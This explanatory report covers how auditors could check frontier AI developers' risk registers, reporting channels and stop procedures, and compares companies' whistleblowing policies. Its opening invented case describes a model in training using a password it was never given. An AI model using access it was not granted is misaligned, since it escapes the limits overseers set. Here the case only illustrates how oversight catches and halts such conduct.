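# Auditing AI developers' internal risk management: risk registers, reporting channels and stop procedures

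## What an audit of internal risk management examines

In an audit, an auditor gathers evidence to check an organisation's claims or practices against stated criteria. Publicly traded companies have their accounts audited every year. Researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for (help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, for example) and what they will do if they find one. A framework only works if people inside the company keep track of risks, staff can report concerns safely, and somebody can stop the work. Outsiders see almost none of this, and an audit of internal risk management is meant to check it.

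### The register, the channel and the stop

An audit of internal risk management focuses on the developer's risk register, reporting channels and stop procedures. A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, each with a severity, an owner responsible for it, the safeguards against it and its current status. A reporting channel is a route by which staff can raise a safety concern, with rules on anonymity, investigation and retaliation. A stop procedure consists of the steps, roles and technical means by which people halt training, testing or release and later resume it. A halt condition is the written trigger for a stop, and decision rights are the written assignment of who may order, refuse or reverse one.

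An invented case shows how the risk register, reporting channel and stop procedure connect. On a Tuesday morning, an engineer at a developer notices that, during a test, a large model still in training used a password that nobody gave it. She files a report through the company's channel and asks to stay anonymous. The risk team looks into it and by noon has opened a register entry for unauthorised access by a model in training. The team rates the severity 4 out of 5, names the head of infrastructure as owner, lists the isolation of the test network as the safeguard and marks the entry open. Under the company's halt condition, any open entry of severity 4 or above requires a pause in the training run concerned, so the duty manager pauses the run at 12:40. On Friday, a committee reads the owner's account of the repair, allows the run to resume and records its reasons.

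Every handover in that story can go wrong. The report may sit unread for a week. Somebody whose launch date depends on the run may get the severity lowered to 3, so the halt condition never applies. The duty manager may find that only another team has the access needed to pause anything. Some of these failures can't be detected from any single document. A severity of 3 looks ordinary in a register, so the auditor has to compare the entry with the engineer's original report to see that somebody lowered it.

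Financial auditors use a technique for this called a walkthrough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US rules for auditors of listed companies, describes it in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls (safeguards and checks) over financial reporting. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and at each important step asks the people there what they understand the procedure to require. Here the auditor would follow the engineer's report instead of a transaction, ending with the committee's note on Friday.

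### Decisions and records instead of model behaviour

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers has focused on their models. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research set a model tasks and measure what it can do, or how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive. Such a test may establish that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether anyone with authority read the result before release. An auditor would have to establish that from minutes, messages and people's memories. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, audits of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and audits of governance, meaning who decides, on what information, and how warnings reach decision-makers. They found little evidence at the time that outside checks covered company-wide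 governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

In one of their sample tests, the auditor looks for documented occasions on which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. In another, the auditor searches unredacted board and committee minutes for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety objection. Neither test requires access to a model. The results still need interpretation. If the framework has never changed a decision, it may be that no model came near a threshold, or that nobody consults the framework. Some technical tests also examine the company's conduct. For example, an auditor can compare cryptographic fingerprints to check that the company released the same model version that went through safety evaluation.

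*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit should examine the whole company. Otherwise it risks what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while the larger risk sits in an internal tool outside the audit's scope. Knowing how the company is governed, including who wrote a given document and what incentives that person had, also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. The paper also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit deserves.

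Model testing is still necessary, because an auditor of governance can establish that the right committee met and had the test results but still not know whether the tests were any good.

Auditors in large organisations usually describe the division of labour with the three lines model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's worldwide association. The IIA issued a revised version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The first line is the managers and staff who run the work and own its risks from day to day; at an AI developer, these are the people who train and release models. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, such as a safety-risk team. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and takes no management decisions, and whose reporting line to the board protects it from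 undue influence, as Mims (2026) summarises it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. In the invented case, the engineer and the duty manager belong to the first line and the team that set the severity belongs to the second; an internal auditor would later check the work of both. A head of internal audit who also runs part of the risk team ends up checking her own work, so the IIA asks for safeguards wherever the roles overlap. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), an early argument for giving AI companies an internal audit team, observed that none of the frontier developers seemed to have one.

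### Four ways of finding out

An auditor can ask people, watch them work, inspect documents, or repeat a check and compare the results. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from least evidence to most, and adds that asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The ranking describes what each method ordinarily yields, so a frank interview may still provide more evidence than a set of forms.

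Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that the risk team gives every staff report the right severity. The team leader can describe how the process should work, but has an interest in the answer. Watching the team handle a report is better, but it covers one occasion, and people tend to be careful when an auditor is in the room. Past reports and register entries cover months when no auditor was present, though somebody may have filled in the forms without assessing the risks. The auditor can also repeat the control by taking the original reports, hiding the severities the team assigned, rating the reports again under the company's written criteria and comparing the results. If the auditor rates eight reports at 4 and the team rated five of those eight at 3, that disagreement, which an interview would not have revealed, needs explaining.

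Stop procedures don't fit this ranking well, because a company will not want to halt an expensive training run so that an auditor can see whether the halt works. The nearest substitute is a drill on a small run, which can show that the technical means of stopping a run work and that the duty manager knows which steps to take. But a drill doesn't reproduce the pressure on that manager when the run is the company's next product, so the auditor also has to examine records of real stops and talk to the people who were there.

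### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

The auditor uses these methods to assess a safeguard's design effectiveness, meaning whether it would work if people carried it out as written, and its operating effectiveness, meaning whether people did carry it out as written over a period. Under the PCAOB's definitions of both, whoever performs the control must have the authority and competence to do it.

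In the duty manager example, the written procedure requires a pause within one hour of any new entry of severity 4 or above. The trigger is clear, somebody is on duty at all hours, and the duty manager has the technical access and the authority to pause the run without asking anyone. An auditor reading this would reasonably judge the design effective. The auditor then checks the records for the past six months and finds twelve such entries. In four cases the manager paused the run within the hour. In the other eight the manager first wrote to the head of research for permission, and the run continued for a day or more while they waited for a reply. The safeguard is therefore well designed but does not work reliably in practice. Rewriting the rule would not help, because it already gives managers the power they were afraid to use.

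Gomez and colleagues cite two real examples of this failure. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them in its 2017 data breach. Audits connected with the Boeing 737 MAX found that procedures were documented but systematically not followed. A reviewer who read only the policies would have been reassured in both cases.

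The conclusions an auditor can support therefore depend on the material the company provides. Organisation charts, charters and policies show what the company intends, and internal procedures and system documentation show whether the design is adequate. To assess how a safeguard operates in practice, the auditor needs incident records, interviews and internal communications, or technical logs if the safeguard is automated. Companies are least willing to share this material because it shows how staff bypass or reinterpret the rules under pressure. Gomez and colleagues argue that without it, an audit can confirm only that suitable policies exist.

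The PCAOB counts tests over a longer period as stronger evidence, because a control that works now may not have worked a few months ago. It also accepts that a control can be effective despite occasional lapses. Showing that a control does not work ordinarily takes less evidence than showing that it does.

### How many records are enough

Some controls operate thousands of times a year, so an auditor cannot check every instance. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raised 2,000 alerts last year, and the procedure requires a person to review each one within a day. The auditor must decide how many alerts to sample at random.

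If staff mishandled 5% of the alerts, or 100 of them, a randomly drawn alert has a 0.95 chance of having been handled properly. The chance that all 59 alerts in a random sample were handled properly is then 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.85%, and it is lower if the failure rate is higher. An auditor who finds no failures in a sample of 59 can therefore say with 95% confidence that staff mishandled fewer than 5% of alerts. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance of missing every failure would be 5.1%.

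The number of clean items needed for any other failure rate p is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Supporting "under 1%" takes 299 clean items, and "under 0.1%" takes 2,995, which is more alerts than this developer has. Accountants have ready-made tables for this. The *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 2.4% after 125 clean items and 1.0% after 300.

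Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, finding no failures in 60 items is acceptable support for a failure rate of no more than 5%, but finding two or more may mean that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. Two failures in 60 is only 3.3%, but a process with a true failure rate of 5% would produce two or fewer about 42% of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes a good process from a bad one. If the auditor selects an alert and cannot test it, for example because the file is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts it as a failure.

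The 5% limit comes from financial auditing, where a missing approval often does no harm and errors can be small. It is poorly suited to grave events. At a failure rate of 4%, the developer above would satisfy the claim "under 5%" despite mishandling 80 alerts, and one of those might have warned of a serious incident. The sensible course is to sample the routine alerts and read every record of the most severe ones. The records of actual stops also need to be read in full, since a developer may have had only three in a year, which is too few for statistical conclusions.

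### Events that nobody recorded

More basically, the arithmetic applies only to the list from which the auditor drew the sample. Suppose staff handled all 2,000 recorded alerts correctly, but another 400 events that deserved an alert never entered the system. The company then mishandled one event in six, yet the auditor would find no errors in a sample of 59 alerts, a sample of 300, or all 2,000.

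An auditor who reads only the risk register cannot find what the developer left out of it. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company makes sales and never records them. The PCAOB points out that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to start from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents, and trace from there to the books. At an AI developer, the equivalent sources would be raw system logs, engineers' chat messages and records of computing use. An auditor might find, for example, that a large training run in the computing records is missing from every approval document. Brundage and colleagues note that such gaps may mean that a company has lost track of its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor.

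The independent source must still exist when the auditor arrives. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, the company had deleted key conversation data under its normal retention schedule before anyone investigated the incident. An auditor should therefore ask early how long the company keeps each log and who can shorten that period.

Reporting channels are the hardest part to audit. A year without reports is equally consistent with employees having no concerns and with their being afraid to report them. The auditor can submit a test report to check that it reaches the register, but this doesn't show whether employees are afraid to use the channel. A concern that an employee noticed but never mentioned leaves no record, so the auditor can learn of it only by asking people in confidence, preferably including former employees. Their accounts are the weakest kind of evidence, but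 the auditor has to rely on them to find the most worrying kind of omission.

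## Risk registers and the internal audit team

Comparing old staff reports with a risk register requires regular access to a company's records, which developers rarely give to outsiders. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers employ their own auditors, who would report to the board of directors. Many board members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and an executive whose career would benefit from a launch has a reason to understate the danger. Under Schuett's proposal, the chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that assessment. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could also go to the auditors if their manager wants to release it anyway.

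Schuett conceded that internal audit has five limits. Audits slow decisions down and annoy the people under review, and the team costs money. Its value depends on whether the individual auditors are able and willing to find fault. Even a good team is only one layer of protection. The most serious limit is the lack of evidence. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, but Schuett wanted it for other benefits and knew of no study of its effectiveness in AI. Schuett also cited a survey of 51 experts, 86% of whom thought these companies should have an internal audit team, but the survey only measured opinion. The paper's later version, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that senior management can capture the auditors.

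### How the team would work

Gomez and colleagues set out a practical design for the internal audit team. The board approves the audit plan, and the auditors sit apart from the product and safety teams and have no financial stake in a launch. Anyone who transfers from a safety team should wait before auditing safeguards they recently helped design. The auditors should be able to see whatever they need. If the company withholds something essential, they can offer only "limited assurance" and must explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

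How long an audit finding stays true depends partly on whether the team audits models, the systems around them or governance. A finding that a model refuses dangerous requests may stop being true as soon as someone discovers a new way around its safeguards. A finding about who may approve a release costs less and lasts longer. Gomez and colleagues would choose what to audit based on the size of the risks. Auditors would start with the worst risks in the register, map the routes by which each could lead to harm, and audit the safeguards along those routes.

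The sample audit plan allots 100 days to the company's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to the filters that block harmful output and 80 to incident response. Schuett suggested starting with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, then growing to between three and five over two years. If these are days of one person's work, two auditors with about 220 working days each could finish only about four audits of this size in a year, leaving most of the risks in the register for later years.

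Timing is also a problem because auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year, whereas major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. An audit finding may be three releases old before anyone revisits it. Gomez and colleagues suggest revising the audit plan during the year, keeping capacity for six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens, and automating checks on areas such as access rights. However, more frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff whose work the auditors are checking.

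A company can staff the team in three ways. Its own employees know the systems and can examine secret material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and may also be selling it consultancy. The company must also either share its secrets with the firm or restrict what the firm can audit. In a mixed arrangement, called co-sourcing, an internal head of audit runs the programme and brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

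Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which the company keeps an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists. That seems sensible, since few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett doubted that any candidate would meet every requirement, and expected companies to train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. But co-sourcing lets the company reserve its most sensitive material for its own auditors. The specialists then see only what the internal team shows them, so readers who see their names on a report may think they were more independent than they were.

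### What a register entry contains

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists items a developer could record for each risk, including an owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, measurable warning signs, measures of how well the safeguards work, and a plan with deadlines. The register should also link each warning sign to the strength of safeguard it requires. In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must meet a specified level of security. The aim is to keep the yearly risk of major economic damage below 1%.

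The sample register in Gomez and colleagues is much less detailed. It lists the theft of model weights by a state with a rating of 15, a steady trend and a last assessment in the third quarter of 2025. Three of its five risks have no assessment date. This is enough to illustrate how auditors choose what to examine first, but the entry has no owner or threshold, so there would be little in it to audit.

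The following entry is invented. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Somebody steals the complete weights of the company's most capable model |
| Cause | 64 accounts can read the complete weights; an attacker could take one over or recruit its holder |
| Severity | 5 out of 5, because the company could not recall a stolen copy |
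| Likelihood | 10–30% a year without safeguards, 1–5% with them (six security specialists, 12 March) |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Safeguards | Two people must approve any export of weights; an alarm reports large transfers out of storage |
| Warning indicator | Number of accounts that can read the complete weights, from a monthly count |
| Threshold | Above 70 accounts, all exports stop until the owner has reduced the number |
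| Action plan | The head of infrastructure cuts the number of accounts to 40 by 30 September |
| Review date | 1 September, or before the next major release if that is sooner |
| Accepted residual risk | Up to 5% a year; the board's risk committee agreed to this on 20 March |

### Following the entry through the company

Suppose an auditor picks this entry in June. She first traces its figures back to their evidence, starting with the six specialists' original estimates. Five specialists put the likelihood with safeguards at 5% or less. The sixth wrote 12%, and somebody left that figure out. She then checks the number of accounts. Instead of asking the security team, she takes a list directly from the system that controls access, and it shows 91 accounts. The monthly count had omitted contractors, so the company passed its own threshold of 70 without noticing, and exports continued.

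Next she works forward from the entry to the safeguards. The storage system recorded 38 exports since March, few enough for her to read them all. Thirty-five had two approvals before the transfer started, but the other three got their second approval afterward. To test whether the system enforces the rule, she arranges for an engineer to request an export of a dummy file with only one approval. Schuett suggests this kind of test, in which an engineer deliberately breaks a policy to see whether anyone catches it. She also asks the head of security what would happen if he refused an export that the head of research wanted.

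To find risks missing from the register, she reads the past year's incident records and checks which entry covers each incident. A record from April describes a hosting partner that kept a copy of an older model's weights for nine days after a joint test ended. No entry covers copies held outside the company. The sixth specialist's notes also mention hosting partners as the reason for the 12% estimate, so the company had two warnings about this risk and didn't record it in either of the places where the board would look.

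| Failed step | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Nobody can produce the original estimates | The likelihood has no known basis, so nobody can say what evidence should change it |
| The register omits the highest estimate | The board accepted the risk without knowing that the specialists disagreed |
| The count of accounts is wrong | The warning indicator can't trigger the threshold, however well staff follow the rule |
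| The count is right but exports continue above 70 | Staff know about the threshold and don't act on it |
| The system accepts one approval | The safeguard relies on good behaviour and would not stop a thief |
| The second approval comes late | Staff treat approval as a formality when they are in a hurry |
| The owner can't refuse an export | The company has assigned the risk to somebody without the power to reduce it |
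| An incident matches no entry | The people who handle incidents don't update the register, or nobody reads their reports |
| The review date passes without a review | The company is running a risk on the strength of an expired decision |

Incident records can't reveal risks that have not yet caused an incident. To find those, the auditor has to compare the register with outside sources, such as research on AI risks and the risks that other developers list, and ask how the company searches for new risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that most of the twelve companies they studied scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

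### Estimating likelihood and severity

The auditor can check almost everything in the invented entry except its most important number, the likelihood of theft. A year without a theft hardly helps her tell whether the yearly likelihood is 5% or 20%, because such a year has a 95% chance of happening in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. The arithmetic that gave a sample of 59 alerts also shows that the company would need 59 years without a theft, under unchanged conditions, to say with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 5%. Even then, somebody might have stolen the weights without leaving a trace.

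*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty. Rare and very severe events have little or no history, so developers may have to rely on expert judgement, and researchers have hardly studied how well that works for frontier AI. Estimates of the likelihood after safeguards are even less certain, because many safeguards are new and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. Tests of a model's capabilities cannot fill the gap, since they measure what the model can do and not how likely harm is.

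Numbers can also make a weak estimate look precise. A common method multiplies a severity out of five by a likelihood out of five. A score of 15 may mean a catastrophe of middling likelihood or a moderate harm that is almost certain, and a board might reasonably treat these differently. Severity scales also have a ceiling, so if the theft of this year's model scores 5, the theft of a far more dangerous model next year would score 5 too. Expert surveys can help a developer decide which risks need an entry, but not how bad the theft of a particular model would be. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks among the risks with the highest severity.

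A partial remedy is to break the event into steps and estimate each one, as Ziosi and colleagues report from recent work on cyber risks. In the invented case, the specialists might put the chance that a capable group attempts a theft this year at 50%, the chance that it then takes over an account at 20%, and the chance that it gets the weights out before anyone stops it at 30%. Multiplying these gives 3%. The company can test the last figure by hiring people to play the thief. If they succeed in three exercises out of four, 30% looks too low. Replacing it with 75% raises the total to 7.5%, which is more than the board accepted. Four exercises are too few to settle the figure, but they give the company good reason to ask the board to reconsider.

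The auditor can also question how the board used the estimate. The top of the specialists' range, as recorded in the register, is 5%, the same as the limit the board accepted, which leaves no room for error. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, developers should include a safety margin to cover faulty assessments and failing safeguards, and Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' own thresholds often lack one. The board may also not have considered longer periods. A constant risk of 5% a year amounts to about 23% over five years.

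### Whether the register is only paperwork

A risk register may have no effect on what a company does, as at Equifax. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. Schuett's later version, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why staff might let this happen. Pausing a project is extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may comply only superficially.

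A risk register is still useful because an auditor can check an entry with an owner, a date and a number, and may find it wrong, which isn't possible with a statement that the company "takes the security of its models seriously". The invented entry said that 64 accounts could read the weights, and an afternoon's work showed that the real number was 91.

Owners, dates and thresholds make a risk register worth keeping only if someone independent of the owners checks them. These checks work well where the problem is neglect, but less well where managers write the register to pass an audit. Managers could set the threshold at 200 accounts, for example, and every check would pass. The auditor therefore also needs the register's earlier versions. If the threshold rose from 70 to 100 in the week that the count reached 72, she should find out who changed it and why. As with a safety framework, she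 should also ask whether any entry changed a decision in the past year.

### What developers have made public

As far as is publicly known, no frontier developer has published its risk register or an internal auditor's report on its AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists risk registers among common risk governance techniques, but this doesn't establish that any particular developer keeps one. Outsiders have to rely mainly on what companies write in their safety frameworks.

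Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Its framework falls under the company's existing governance procedures, which include independent internal audit, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure. Anthropic scored 25%. Its framework mentions internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments, but no internal audit function.

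The scores for tracking risks are higher but harder to interpret. Nvidia scored 75% and describes a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards", which sounds like a register. OpenAI also scored 75%, but the passage the researchers quote is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. A company could run excellent tests and still have no list of who is responsible for each risk. Only Microsoft explicitly designates risk owners, by delegating authority to particular senior executives.

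A company can reword its framework much faster than it can change its habits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave xAI 75% for defining risk owners in July 2025. By December, Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% on the same point. xAI had revised its framework while they were working, which may explain the drop, but outsiders cannot tell whether responsibilities inside the company changed. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company that promises less in public may have stronger governance in private, and vice versa. Published thresholds also remain a weak point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that OpenAI make the thresholds in its framework measurable.

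Some developers have internal auditors somewhere in the corporate group. Schuett looked at the filings of large listed companies and found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all seemed to have internal audit teams. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, but its framework doesn't show whether Alphabet's auditors ever examine frontier AI risks. Anthropic may soon need an internal audit team too. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI (3)* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing, and many exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, require listed companies to have an internal audit function. But auditors hired to satisfy an exchange could still spend nearly all their time on the company's finances.

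## Scoring companies' published whistleblowing policies

Outsiders know more about developers' reporting channels than about their risk registers, because a few companies have published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a partial one in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, has campaigned since July 2025 for other developers to do the same. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

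### How the scoring works

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, scored eight companies' whistleblowing rules against 29 criteria. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the exercise in July 2026 and added a ninth company, Mistral. Most of the criteria draw on ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, on guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and on the EU's whistleblowing directive. Others are specific to AI, such as whether a company protects staff who report breaches of its safety framework.

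The researchers rated each company from 0 to 10 on each criterion, using its policies, code of conduct, safety framework and answers to a survey. They gave a 0 where they had no information. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, governance of the system, and AI safety. The published figures imply that a company's overall score is the average of its five group averages. Each of the four criteria in the AI safety group therefore counts twice as much as each of the eight in the reporting channels group.

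The table gives the scores on the criteria that matter most to someone with a danger to report. Each cell shows the November 2025 score followed by the July 2026 score.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way contact | 10 → 10 | 10 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Information on outside reporting and the right to use it | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 8 | 3 → 3 |
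| Outsourced channel | 0 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Separate route for reports about executives | 7 → 0 | 5 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Explicit ban on retaliation, with examples | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Monitoring for retaliation for 12 months | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 → 5.7 | 4.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.6 | 2.2 → 4.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

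DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero on everything both times. Alibaba scored 0.5 overall both times, and Mistral scored 0.5 in 2026. A low score may mean only that a company has disclosed little. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part of the 2026 survey, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but has not published the policy.

The leading companies' averages are too close to support a ranking. The 2026 table gives Google four scores of 10 in the AI group but lists their average as 9. Correcting this would raise Google's overall score from 5.6 to about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are based on policies that anyone can read, whereas Google's are based on its own survey answers, which outsiders can't compare with the internal policy. Anthropic's score also describes a channel for only one kind of concern. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial)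 Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the published document covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to unreleased policies.

### What each feature prevents

Anonymous two-way contact usually works through a website. An employee files a report, receives a case number and a password, and logs in later to answer the investigators' questions. Without this contact, investigators may have to drop an anonymous report because one detail is missing. OpenAI (2026) warns staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Software can't guarantee anonymity, because the details in a report can narrow down who wrote it, for example if only four engineers watched the test it describes.

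The 2026 scores on this criterion are hard to accept. OpenAI fell from 10 to 0, although its January 2026 policy states that the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line hotline without learning who they are. Google and Meta also fell from 10 to 0, and the table gives no reasons. Anyone who relies on these scores should also read the policies.

A right to report outside the company lets staff take a warning to a regulator, without telling their employer, when managers have heard it and wrongly decided that nothing needs to change. A contract can undermine this right. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down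 after press coverage.

The Future of Life Institute therefore also checks whether companies explicitly exempt safety reports from such agreements. In 2026 Anthropic and Google scored 9 on this, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute considered Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable but thought this conduct undermined them.

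When a company outsources its whistleblowing channel, an outside firm receives each report first, which makes it harder for a manager to delete the report or trace its author through the company's computers. But someone inside the company still decides what to do about the report. Anthropic, for example, uses NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the reports go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for its safety framework.

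A report about an executive needs a separate route because the normal one may lead to the person it accuses. In the invented case of the model and the password, suppose the engineer discovers that the head of research ordered the risk team to lower the severity. If her report goes through the normal route, he may read it, guess who wrote it and help choose the investigator. Even an honest investigator would have to question someone who can influence the investigator's own pay. Reporting to a board committee avoids both problems, as long as the executive doesn't sit on it.

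It is unclear which companies have such a route. The institute raised OpenAI's score from 5 to 10, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. The policy's text supports AIWI's finding. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case and may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but it doesn't tell staff how to reach the committee. OpenAI may have described a route in its survey answers. Anthropic's score fell from 7 to 0. In the version of its policy AIWI read in December 2025, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to Anthropic's president, who is also an executive.

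A ban on retaliation is more useful with examples, because managers rarely admit to punishing somebody for a report. OpenAI's examples include cutting a person's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a bad review after reporting a danger has to argue that the review wasn't honest. In some types of cases, such as harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation. But retaliation such as a missed promotion might come ten months later, and no company scored above 0 for monitoring that lasts a year.

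### AIWI's criticism of OpenAI's policy

AIWI, with contributions from outside whistleblowing specialists, sent OpenAI a critique of its original three-page policy. The January 2026 revision is 13 pages long, and AIWI considers it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer. By AIWI's count, it at least partly addresses 8 of 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was under way before the critique arrived.

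AIWI's most basic objection is that a company policy may not give employees rights they can enforce. Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and employment contracts commonly preserve this freedom whatever the company's policies promise. An OpenAI engineer dismissed after reporting a danger could show a court the company's written promise not to retaliate, but the court might not treat it as binding. She would then need a statute that protects her, and the best-known federal one, the Dodd-Frank Act, might not. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who report only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

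OpenAI could also keep important evidence out of a retaliation case. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers, and AIWI notes that the policy doesn't rule out claiming privilege over discussions about reports. An auditor might not see those discussions either. AIWI also found no right of appeal, and too little detail to judge whether the compliance team, which manages the hotline, is independent of the legal department and senior executives.

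The policy is OpenAI's main public answer to these concerns. It prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and a person who retaliates may lose their job. Staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first. The main text doesn't address whether employees could enforce these promises in court. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) describes how the boundary between trade secrets and protected disclosures came into dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

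Another weakness is that OpenAI commits to less for AI safety concerns than for misconduct reports. For a misconduct report, it aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally provides an update within 30 days. When somebody escalates an AI safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding the matter with enough information, and may then pass it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadlines and promises only to tell the person when the review is over.

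OpenAI reasons that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, and that resolving such concerns takes a lot of context. This applies to questions of judgement, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release, but some safety reports are about facts that an investigator can establish, just as they could establish whether somebody falsified an expense claim. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, among AI safety concerns. If an engineer reports that a team skipped a required test, the investigation may therefore depend on whether somebody decides at the outset that the team skipped it on purpose. An auditor should read a sample of reports and check how the company classified them.

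OpenAI received 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months. Its policy sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct, which the scores do not show.

AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally, partly because 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. However, most people report internally first, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The gap between 75% and 95% suggests some extra risk, but the two figures describe different groups of people. Someone who goes only to a regulator may also escape retaliation because the employer never finds out.

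### California's whistleblower rules

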